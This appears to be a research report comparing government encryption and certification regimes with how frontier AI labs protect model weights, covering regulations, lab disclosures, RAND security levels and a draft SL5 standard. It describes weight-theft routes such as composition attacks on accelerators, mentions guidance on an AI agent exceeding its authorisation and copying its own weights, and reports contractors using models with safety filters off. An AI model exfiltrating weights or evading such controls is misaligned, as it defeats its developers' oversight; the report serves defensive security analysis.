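The table gives the current dates for the UK, the EU and Australia. The UK dates come from *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2025, and from a later NCSC statement. The EU dates come from European Commission slides (Da Pieve, 2026), and the Australian dates come from the Australian Signals Directorate.

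| Date | UK | EU | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | None | Member states have national roadmaps | Organisations have a refined plan |
| 2028 | Organisations have identified what needs upgrading and made a plan | None | Migration has begun with critical systems and data |
| End of 2030 | Highest-priority work is complete by 1 January 2031 | High-risk uses have migrated | Migration is complete |
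| 2035 | All systems have migrated | Remaining uses have migrated | None |

The end of 2030 is therefore an important date in all three places and for key establishment in sensitive US civilian systems. Da Pieve applies the EU's last deadline to every level of risk, while *UK post-quantum cryptography*, from the British industry association techUK, mentions only medium-risk uses.

None of these dates binds every private company. According to techUK, the British dates are advisory. The NIS Cooperation Group (2025), a body of EU member states, addresses its roadmap to governments. Australian agencies can make the directorate's advice compulsory, either directly or through their contracts.

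The NCSC repeated its 2031 date in late 2026 after an NSA advisory about a threat to some cryptographic systems in use. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the NCSC has not changed its recommended timelines.

Governments differ more in their technical advice than in their dates. France encourages hybrids, while Australia neither recommends nor prohibits them. PQC Countdown's *Australian Signals Directorate* reports that Australia will also stop accepting ML-KEM-768, AES-128 and AES-192 after 2030. The page is an unsigned secondary source, but if it is right, Australia's requirements will end up close to CNSA 2.0.

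### Which rules apply to an AI data centre?

The EU's NIS2 Directive requires many data-centre and cloud providers to have policies on cryptography and to use encryption where appropriate. It does not require BSI approval or a FIPS certificate. The directive's definition of data-centre services covers a company that rents data-centre space to a lab but excludes in-house data centres, so a lab that trains in its own building may fall outside this category.

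The EU's AI Act addresses model weights more directly, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit. The Act applies to models sold in the EU even if the developer trained them elsewhere, so it can affect a cluster in the Gulf or Asia.

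National rules can also bind private operators that a government considers critical. Saudi Arabia's cybersecurity controls, which include cryptography requirements, cover private companies that run critical national infrastructure. China's Cryptography Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure to use commercial encryption where other laws require it and to have its security assessed. Whether an AI data centre qualifies depends on how the government classifies it.

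The rules on classified data apply when an operator handles such data for a government. Under BSI's terms, a private company can obtain approved German encryptors for its own protection only if the interior ministry recognises a threat of industrial espionage and BSI or another trusted institution distributes the keys. The company needs BSI's agreement to use the equipment abroad.

The United States can impose further conditions when it licenses exports of AI chips. Its January 2025 "AI diffusion" rule would have required approved operators of large overseas data centres to meet FedRAMP High, which includes encryption in transit and at rest. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. When it approved chip exports to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia that November, it announced "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but gave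 no encryption terms. An operator would have to check its own licence for any such terms.

### One link for an American and a German customer

Suppose a lab runs a link between Virginia and Frankfurt. A US defence agency wants to use it for an unclassified national security system, and a German ministry wants to send EU RESTRICTED documents over it.

| | US agency | German ministry |
|---|---|---|
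| Product approval | NIAP listing | BSI approval and a second EU evaluation |
| Key establishment | ML-KEM-1024, with P-384 in IKEv2 | Hybrid preferred |
| Signatures | ML-DSA-87, or LMS or XMSS for firmware | A classical signature alongside ML-DSA preferred |
| Product from the other side of the Atlantic | Possible through a recognised evaluation against an accepted profile | Temporary EU approval only |

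A certificate from a third country may satisfy neither the US government nor the EU. In March 2025, Canada certified two ranges of Ethernet encryptors from Senetas, an Australian company. But the certificates are for a general assurance level rather than conformance to a NIAP profile, and Senetas could normally get only an interim EU approval.

A European manufacturer has a better chance than an American one of satisfying both the US and the EU with one product, because NIAP can accept an evaluation from abroad, while the EU reserves full approval for products that a member state has evaluated first. The product would still have to meet NIAP's profiles. A device that encrypts Ethernet in its own format, for example, could not pass the MACsec tests.

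The cryptographic differences are easier to resolve. Using pre-shared keys for the traffic would avoid the dispute over hybrids. LMS could sign the firmware for both customers, since BSI has generally accepted hash-based signatures without an added classical signature. Remote administration over TLS would still need separate settings for each customer.

Updates would remain a problem, because the manufacturer would have to satisfy BSI, the second EU evaluator and NIAP whenever it fixed a flaw, and one customer might get approval months before the other. Some EU entries reduce this delay by covering a series of versions, such as 3.10.x, instead of a single release.

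If no product has both approvals, the lab could put two encryptors in series at each end, one approved for each customer. With a 40 Gb/s European device in the path, sending the 2 TB of weights would take nearly seven minutes. The lab would also need BSI's agreement to install the German equipment in Virginia. If the American data were classified, the German encryptor would not count as one of the NSA's two layers, so the lab would need either a Type 1 encryptor or two CSfC products at each end in addition to the German one.

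## How far do frontier AI labs fall short of these regimes?

Frontier AI labs publish too little about their encryption for outsiders to measure exactly how far they fall short. OpenAI states that it encrypts its model weights in storage and in transit, and Anthropic lists encryption among its network protections. Neither company names a validated module, a post-quantum algorithm or an evaluated product in its statement. Google DeepMind refers to Google's general security infrastructure. The labs may well have controls that they leave out of their public statements, since a detailed account would also help thieves.

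### What the labs say

The most direct statement is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. The framework says OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption "at rest and in transit", monitoring, detailed logs and access controls such as approval by more than one person. It does not specify the encryption algorithm, the number of encryption layers or who holds the keys.

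OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for the company's more capable models. OpenAI also paused internal work on one of them, Astra, where that work did not yet meet the stricter controls. The enhanced encryption could be a second layer, stricter key handling, or encryption somewhere that had none before.

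OpenAI gives more detail about how it protects customers' data. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, it promises AES-256 for stored data and TLS 1.2 or higher for data in transit, and it lets business customers control their own keys. The promise does not cover OpenAI's weights, though the company may protect them in the same way. Even if it did cover them, TLS 1.2 would not satisfy CNSA 2.0, because post-quantum key establishment needs TLS 1.3.

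Anthropic's public documents focus on controls other than encryption. In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, the set of protections it applies to its more dangerous models, Anthropic mentions encryption briefly in a list of network protections. The company had added more than 100 controls, and in the report it gave most space to limits on outgoing data, approval by a second person and restrictions on the software employees can run.

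In February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable controls for protecting weights, and encryption was not one of them. The omission is weak evidence that encryption is missing, because drive encryption is so common that a lab might not consider it notable, and Anthropic withheld some details for security reasons. The list may also be out of date, since Anthropic published a second risk report in August, which a security commentator reviews in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

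Anthropic comes closest to the government regimes when it says its security programme incorporates standards from NIST 800-53, the catalogue that contains FedRAMP's encryption controls. But one of those controls, SC-13, lets an organisation decide which cryptography it needs, so a company can draw on the catalogue without using validated modules.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a "Security Level 2+" for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its examples of the extra measures include background checks, teams that watch for insider threats and simulated attacks, but not encryption. It takes the goals for its levels from a framework by the research organisation RAND, but not that framework's list of concrete measures. The level therefore doesn't show what encryption a model has. Google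 DeepMind relies on Google's common infrastructure for security, so evidence about Google's hardware is more informative.

Much less is known about Meta and xAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists both among 12 developers that have published such policies, but having a policy is not evidence of encryption. Both companies also run large data centres of their own, so a cloud provider's certificates would reveal little about how they protect their training clusters.

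The cloud providers' hardware offers some indirect evidence about Anthropic, which serves Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The security engine on AWS's Nitro cards, which handle networking and storage for its servers, had almost finished FIPS 140-3 validation in June 2026. Some of the servers that run Claude therefore probably contain a certified module, though it may not be the one that encrypts the weights.

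### The gap, control by control

In the table, "stated" means the lab has made the claim publicly, "inferred" means the host's hardware suggests the claim is true, and "unknown" means public evidence does not settle the question. Every entry for Meta and xAI would be "unknown".

| Control | What the regimes ask | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated modules | An active FIPS 140-3 certificate for the exact version in use | Inferred: probably present on some AWS servers | Unknown | Unknown | Low: outsiders cannot tell which modules handle the weights |
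| CNSA 2.0 algorithms | AES-256, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87 | Unknown | Unknown for weights; AES-256 stated for customer data | Unknown; Google has stated a 2029 target for its post-quantum migration | Low |
| Evaluated link encryption | NIAP-listed devices, tested with the MACsec or VPN gateway module | Stated: network encryption. Unknown: products | Stated: encryption in transit. Unknown: products | Unknown | Fairly high that Anthropic and OpenAI encrypt some links; low for the products |
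| Two independent layers at rest | Two listed products with separate secrets | Unknown | Stated: encryption at rest. Unknown: a second layer | Unknown | Fairly high for one layer at OpenAI; low for two |
| Two independent layers in transit | Two listed products with separate keys and administrators | Stated: network encryption. Unknown: a second layer | Stated: encryption in transit. Unknown: a second layer | Unknown | Low for two layers |
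| Key custody | Control of the keys divided between the two layers | Stated: a second person approves access to weights. Unknown: who holds the keys | Stated: more than one person approves access. Unknown: who holds the keys | Unknown | Low |
| Outside assessment | An accredited laboratory tests the product, and an official accepts the risk of the whole system | Stated: SOC 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and CSA STAR | Stated: SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other external assessments | Stated: penetration tests. Unknown: who carries them out | High that assessments take place; low that they test the encryption |

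Requiring an employee to get a colleague's approval before opening a checkpoint does not divide control of the keys. The storage system may still fetch the key automatically whenever it restarts. An administrator of the key server could then decrypt a stolen copy without anyone's approval, and so might staff at a cloud company that held the keys.

The NSA separates the administrators of its two layers partly to stop one insider from defeating both. Anthropic does not claim to stop such an insider. In May 2025, it revised its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer requires protection against any sophisticated insiders. It defines them as people who have continuing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access.

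Anthropic also excludes nation-state attackers with novel attack methods from the threats it aims to stop, and says that stopping them would need "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The NSA's rules for classified data are meant to protect it from foreign intelligence services. Some of the gap therefore reflects the goals labs set for themselves, and a lab could fully meet its own standard without any of the NSA's extra layers.

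### Three kinds of shortfall

A lab may have no protection at a given point, it may have protection without a certificate, or it may need protection for which no certifiable product exists. These shortfalls call for different remedies. In the reference cluster, for example, each of the 16,384 accelerator ports connects to a switch. If the lab leaves MACsec off, the link is unencrypted. If it turns MACsec on with a network card that has no FIPS 140-3 certificate, the link is encrypted, but the encryption is uncertified. If a customer then requires NIAP-listed products at both ends, the lab can buy a listed switch but no listed card.

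Missing protection is the most serious shortfall and the hardest to confirm from outside. The protections labs most likely lack are a second layer of encryption and encryption of the traffic between accelerators. No law requires a private lab to have either, and a second layer means buying and managing another set of products.

The NSA's rules allow plaintext inside a site approved for classified work, so leaving the traffic between accelerators unencrypted would not always break them. A lab that left this traffic unencrypted on the same grounds would need physical security comparable to that of an approved site.

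In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security practices, including work towards "air-gapped" operation, in which computers have no connection to outside networks. It had not focused on bringing physical security to the same level, and it added the physical security of its data centres to a set of goals for July 2027.

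Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, though in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. The roadmap's goals are also not binding. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic says missing them would reflect poorly on it but makes no "hard commitments".

Anthropic is also building its own data centres and using more "bare-metal" servers, which a customer controls directly without the cloud provider's usual software layer. A lab that rents an ordinary cloud service can inherit the provider's encryption, certificates and key management. In its own data centre, the lab has to choose the encryption modules, track their versions and decide who holds the keys. Anthropic could therefore end up with fewer certified modules after the move even if its security improved.

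The second kind of shortfall, encryption without a certificate, is probably common. OpenAI's encryption falls short in this way unless the company uses validated modules. A lab that buys new accelerators at launch will almost always have some uncertified equipment, because certification lags behind hardware releases. Google's Inline Crypto Engine and Microsoft's encryption library for DPUs were still awaiting certificates in November 2026 but may already be protecting data.

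Such encryption may be sound, but the lab has no independent evidence that it is. A lab can often fix this easily in software by encrypting checkpoints with a validated library, but for hardware encryption it usually has to wait for the vendor to offer a validated product.

Uncertified protection can still be useful. Anthropic now cryptographically signs all internal traffic that carries tokens, the pieces of text its models read and write. The signatures have caught one rare and harmless error. Signing does not keep the data secret, so it would not replace encryption on these links.

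A lab cannot close the third kind of shortfall, even by spending more. For example, the NSA's Components List leaves out key servers, parallel file systems and object stores, and a lab cannot buy a certified Type 1 encryptor for a 400 Gb/s port. It can use good products instead, but nobody has evaluated them for this purpose.

In a 2024 post on secure infrastructure, OpenAI proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach the GPU, with keys that only authorised GPUs could use. An intruder who controlled the storage system or the host computer would find only ciphertext. FIPS 140-3 can cover the encryption module inside a GPU, as the H100's certificate shows. But the NSA's capability packages deal with networks and stored data, so a lab that built this system would have no approved design to follow.

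For links between data centres, by contrast, the NSA's list includes suitable products for both layers of encryption. If a lab sends weights between sites with less protection, it does so because of its own priorities rather than a lack of products.

### What have outsiders checked?

The labs' certifications are evidence of good practice, but they cover different things from the government regimes. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an accounting firm tests whether the controls a company has described worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification covers how a company manages its security risks. An auditor could confirm that drive encryption was on without testing the encryption module's random number generator or checking whether a laboratory had examined that version of the module.

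Anthropic also hired outside auditors to review its original design for ASL-3. It reports that they made important suggestions but does not list them. Google tests its infrastructure for weaknesses, but a commentary on the latest version of its safety framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

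New laws have so far produced more disclosure than testing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says that its framework covers how it protects model weights and that the law leaves companies free to choose their safety measures. The law makes it harder for a lab to drop a published commitment quietly, but a lab does not need a FIPS certificate to comply.

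The EU's code of practice is more specific about encryption. METR's (2025) template for company safety frameworks, based mainly on the code, includes encryption among the measures for protecting unreleased weights. OpenAI's promise to encrypt weights at rest and in transit closely matches the code's provisions. The code does not require a validated module, so a lab can keep that promise with an uncertified product.

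Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. These evaluators could in principle inspect its key management and encryption, but Anthropic has not said that they will. Its next planned step is a proposal, due by 15 December 2026, on how governments can support such access.

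*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, the most relevant outside challenge, argues that a competent corporate espionage team at a company that hosts the weights (Amazon, Microsoft or Google) could extract them from a machine in the company's own data centre. Drive and link encryption would not prevent this, because the machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

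The argument is plausible if someone has unlimited physical access, but it does not show that any employee has such access unobserved. Anthropic requires its hosting partners to protect against insiders, keep audit logs and require approval for access. Outsiders cannot tell how well these measures work. The best technical defence is confidential computing, but even this is hard to secure against an attacker who can open the machine.

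Actual incidents have revealed more about access controls than about encryption. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, and that the flaw had been open for several weeks. Anthropic says nobody took any weights. The contractors used the models through an ordinary interface, so stronger encryption would not have stopped them.

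Congress has asked questions about Anthropic's security but has not published a test of its encryption. After three security incidents involving Anthropic's models, Rep. Casar's office wrote to the company that it had not fully answered earlier questions, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach. If those systems include a server that loads checkpoints, an attacker who controlled the model might be able to read the weights after the drives had decrypted them.

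## Are these regimes the right benchmark for protecting model weights?

Government encryption rules are a good benchmark for weights stored on a drive or sent between sites, but a poor one for weights in use, because an accelerator has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. The rules for classified systems partly make up for this by also requiring guards, clearances and isolated networks, which a lab would lack if it copied only the encryption. Standards written for AI labs are meant to cover weights in use as well, but the most detailed one is still an early draft.

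### The case for the government rules

Labs face much the same adversary as governments do, because a frontier model is an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI labs, is meant to stop an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could probably find a flaw in any single commercial encryptor, which is the problem the NSA's two-layer rule addresses.

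Governments and labs use their secrets differently. A diplomatic cable can stay encrypted in an archive until one of a few cleared readers opens it, whereas a lab runs its weights on thousands of processors all day, and many of its researchers expect to work with them. Some experts interviewed for RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic.

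The rules also reflect decades of attacks that most companies have never faced. RAND recounts how the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and gained access to dozens of countries' secrets. The NSA's checks on supplier ownership and its preference for two manufacturers guard against this kind of attack.

Governments' record is mixed, however. Intruders used a subcontractor's stolen credential to break into the US Office of Personnel Management and reach tens of millions of background-check records. Encrypting the links and drives would not have stopped someone who could log in. Governments can also weaken their own standards. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, and cryptographers soon suspected that the NSA had designed it with a back door. NIST withdrew it only after leaked documents strengthened that suspicion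 in 2013. Until then, modules that used it could pass FIPS testing. This is a good reason to prefer algorithms that independent cryptographers have studied closely, such as AES and ML-KEM.

Outside testing finds mistakes that vendors miss. In the early years of FIPS 140, NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in nearly half of the first 164 modules they tested. The figure is more than 20 years old and vendors now have better tools, but it shows that vendors were often wrong to think their modules were secure. The best counterargument is the Ivanti case, which shows that a laboratory can test a product thoroughly and still leave out the function that matters.

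Government customers will ask for certificates anyway, so a lab could save effort by using certified equipment everywhere. But it could also satisfy these customers with a separate service and leave its training cluster unchanged, unless the planned rule for federal contractors covers more than that service.

### The case against them

Certification lags hardware, by more than four years for NVIDIA's H100, so a lab that used only certified equipment would fall behind its competitors. But a lab doesn't need every chip to be certified, because it can use a validated software library to encrypt checkpoints and transfers between sites.

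The fastest approved encryptors are also too slow for the network inside an AI cluster. The rules for classified data allow unencrypted traffic inside an approved building, so this objection applies mainly to labs with less secure buildings. Those labs could use the encryption built into their network cards and accept that nobody has certified it.

Prescriptive frameworks may also draw attention away from an organisation's own needs, RAND warns. A lab could spend a year replacing 16,384 network cards with certified ones while a researcher kept the weights on a laptop. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights. The problem with flexible frameworks, RAND notes, is that they let organisations reach "wildly different conceptions" of what they need. NIST's control SC-13 allows this by letting each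 company choose its own cryptography.

### Why encryption stops at the accelerator

The most important objection is that link and drive encryption do not protect weights in use. To produce each word, an accelerator multiplies the weights by numbers calculated from the prompt, which requires the weights in plaintext. Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, is far too slow for a frontier model. If each running copy of the reference model occupied 32 accelerators, the cluster would hold 512 plaintext copies at once. An intruder who controlled the servers running one copy could read it without breaking any cipher.

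Confidential computing narrows this gap. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues want from accelerators, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each accelerator.
2. At start-up, the accelerator checks the signature on its firmware. It then uses the identity key to prove to a remote computer which firmware it is running.
3. If the proof is valid, the lab's key server can release the key that decrypts the weights.
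4. The accelerator blocks the host server's access to its memory, and only then decrypts the weights.
5. The accelerator encrypts whatever has to leave before it lets the host read that memory again.

An intruder on the host would see only ciphertext. Current products do not offer that much protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected area of the server's main processor, and manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim to stop.

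Even a well-isolated accelerator has to accept instructions from the host, and a compromised host could combine individually harmless instructions to steal the weights. For example, if the accelerator may copy data within its memory and send a block of results to the host, the host could order it to copy the weights into the results block and then request the results. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two defences. The firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in a research design called Ascend-CC, or the lab could merge operations into larger programs and verify that none of these programs leaks data.

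FIPS modules and encrypted links are not enough on their own, because they don't protect data while it is in use. This is less of a problem for the full classified rules, which also rely on guards, clearances and isolation inside the building. These controls sometimes fail too. Robert Hanssen had the clearances his FBI job required while he was spying for Moscow.

### RAND's five security levels

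A RAND report that draws on interviews with more than 30 experts defines five security levels (SLs), which a lab can use to match its protection to the attacker it expects. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it asks of encryption | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and over untrusted networks | Access controls and logs |
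| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Keys in a key management system; encrypted disks; network traffic encrypted by default | Central control of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Whatever NIST SP 800-171 requires | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Confidential computing, when available | Hardware limits on output; FedRAMP High; four layers |
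| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keys with no means of recovery | An isolated network; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information; eight layers |

A layer here is any independent barrier, so SL5 doesn't call for eight rounds of encryption.

Three of RAND's levels borrow from government regimes. SL3 borrows from SP 800-171, NIST's rules for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified data. SL4 borrows from FedRAMP High, and SL5 from the protections for Top Secret information. RAND also adds controls designed for weights, so it treats government regimes as parts of a benchmark. The FedRAMP High standard, now Class D, is less specific than it was in 2024 because providers now fill in most of the details themselves.

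The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about limiting output. Supporters thought a limit could prevent theft without much harm to legitimate work, while opponents thought it would be ineffective and very disruptive. They agreed much more widely that confidential computing was the next important step. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and it did not intend the levels as a compliance regime.

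### Standards and guidance since 2024

The most detailed successor is the draft by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026). They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft adds to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

Under the draft, systems that can read the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. The enclaves are part of a larger network with no outside connections, and hardware limits how much data can leave each one. Encryption has three main uses:

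- Accelerators encrypt everything they send to one another.
- Two encryptors from different suppliers protect each link between sites. Both need modules validated to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3.
- Encrypted drives carry any transfer too large for the outbound limit.

A full set of weights would therefore travel by courier rather than over the encrypted links. The draft doesn't specify a post-quantum algorithm for those links, so a lab would have to add the CNSA 2.0 requirements itself.

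Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough against this attacker or whether a lab needs Type 1 encryptors. They are also unsure whether even several encryptors in series can secure a long-distance link against a nation state. Because a private lab has no government accreditor, their draft lets the company's own chief security officer approve its buildings, which gives up some of the independent checking that makes government regimes valuable.

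The contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former NSA cybersecurity director, but according to the acknowledgments, being listed does not imply endorsement.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends its earlier framework to the techniques and design knowledge behind the models. It identifies 44 ways to steal this knowledge and proposes a separate set of five security levels. Encryption can protect these insights even less than it protects weights in use, because an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation.

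US agencies have so far produced voluntary guidance. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the same catalogue to AI. (A September 2026 executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The project covers model weights and plans a set of controls for developers, but the latest document it lists is a January outline on predictive AI. In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the controls for moderate-impact systems, which is a much lower starting point than SL5.

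*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), comes closer to the problem of stolen weights. It covers cases in which an AI agent, rather than a human thief, goes beyond what its operator authorised. It advises labs to look for and restrict channels through which an agent could copy weights, and to send any network traffic the agent needs through a monitored gateway. The same measures would hinder a human intruder. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which labs test models.

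In 2025, the NSA and foreign partners issued guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) lists the main subjects of that guidance as the origin of data, digital signatures and trusted infrastructure.

### How have weights leaked so far?

In the best-known leaks, the weights escaped after the developer had shared them, not through a tapped link or a stolen drive, so encrypting the developer's own network would not have helped. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, or arguably two, and cites reports about Meta and Mistral. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and somebody posted the weights on a public forum within days. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

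Two cases are too few to show how a foreign intelligence service would steal model weights. A spy agency that tapped a link would try to keep the theft secret, and the victim might never find out. Thieves also steal data-centre hardware. RAND describes a Chicago facility where robbers overpowered a guard and took servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. The record supports prioritising controls on access and copying, but it does not justify leaving links and drives unencrypted.

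### Three benchmarks for the reference cluster

A lab could follow the full rules for classified systems. It could instead use FIPS-validated modules with CNSA 2.0 algorithms and leave the rest of its security as it is. Or it could adopt a purpose-built standard, of which the SL5 draft is the best available example. The table shows how each option would address the main ways an attacker could reach the weights.

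| Attack | Full classified rules | FIPS modules with CNSA 2.0 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping a link between sites | Stops it with two layers | Stops it unless the one layer fails | Stops it with two layers; full weights go by courier |
| Stealing a drive that has locked | Stops it with two layers | Stops it | Stops it |
| Tapping traffic between accelerators | Relies on guards | Stops it only where cards encrypt | Stops it with encryption |
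| Taking over a server that runs the model | Makes it hard to get the weights out | Does not stop it | Blocks the server's access and limits outbound data |
| Misusing authorised access | Reduces the risk with clearances and monitoring | Does not stop it | Reduces the risk with vetting, two-person approval and outbound limits |
| Opening a running accelerator | Relies on guards | Little protection | Adds tamper protection to guards |

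If a lab followed the full rules for classified data, encryption would be a small part of the cost. A pair of 100 Gb/s Type 1 encryptors lists at $310,000, and the building and staff would cost far more. The lab would need a site built to government specifications and employees with clearances, for which foreign researchers are normally ineligible. It could not start without a government sponsor, because a private lab cannot grant clearances or accredit itself. The delay would probably be years unless the lab already had a suitable building.

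*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. That view is consistent with using the classified rules as the benchmark but doesn't require it. RAND's SL5 is closer to an endorsement of those rules because it calls for protection equivalent to what they provide.

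**FIPS modules with CNSA 2.0** would be the cheapest and quickest of the three to adopt. A lab could start encrypting checkpoints with a validated AES-256 library almost at once, then upgrade the links between its sites as post-quantum products become available. Certified network cards would take longer, and requiring them could delay a new cluster by a year or more. The planned contractor rule comes closest to official support for this option, but it would require NIST's FIPS and not the NSA's stricter algorithms.

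The SL5 draft, a standard written for protecting model weights, would stop the most attacks on weights in use, but parts of it depend on accelerators that manufacturers have not yet built. Its limit on outbound data does not, so a lab could add the limit much sooner. To make copying the reference model's 2 TB of weights take a year, the lab would have to limit outbound data to about 63 KB a second, roughly 800,000 times slower than one of the cluster's ports. At 4 bytes per token, that is enough for about 300 AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second. A thief who compressed the weights to 4 bits per parameter could copy them in three months, so the lab would need a lower limit or a good chance of detecting the theft within that time.

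Moving weights between sites would be slower but manageable. Two 7.68 TB drives can hold the 14 TB checkpoint, and a courier who delivers them in eight hours moves data at an average of 3.9 Gb/s. That is fast enough for a backup but far too slow for a training run that exchanges 2 TB of gradients at every step, so the lab would have to keep each run in one building or find a training method that needs to synchronise only about once a day.

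The SL5 Task Force is the main supporter of this approach. Its more than 50 collaborators include lab decision-makers, data-centre operators and chip makers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Nevo, the lead author on RAND's report, also supports it, and in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

The draft prohibits connections to outside networks, so it suits a lab that uses its best model mainly for its own research. A public service is much harder to protect by limiting outbound data, because if it sent customers a million tokens a second, its normal output would equal the size of the weights in less than six days. A lab that sold access to the same model would need other protection for the copies that serve customers, and a thief who could not reach the enclave would try to steal one of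 those copies instead.
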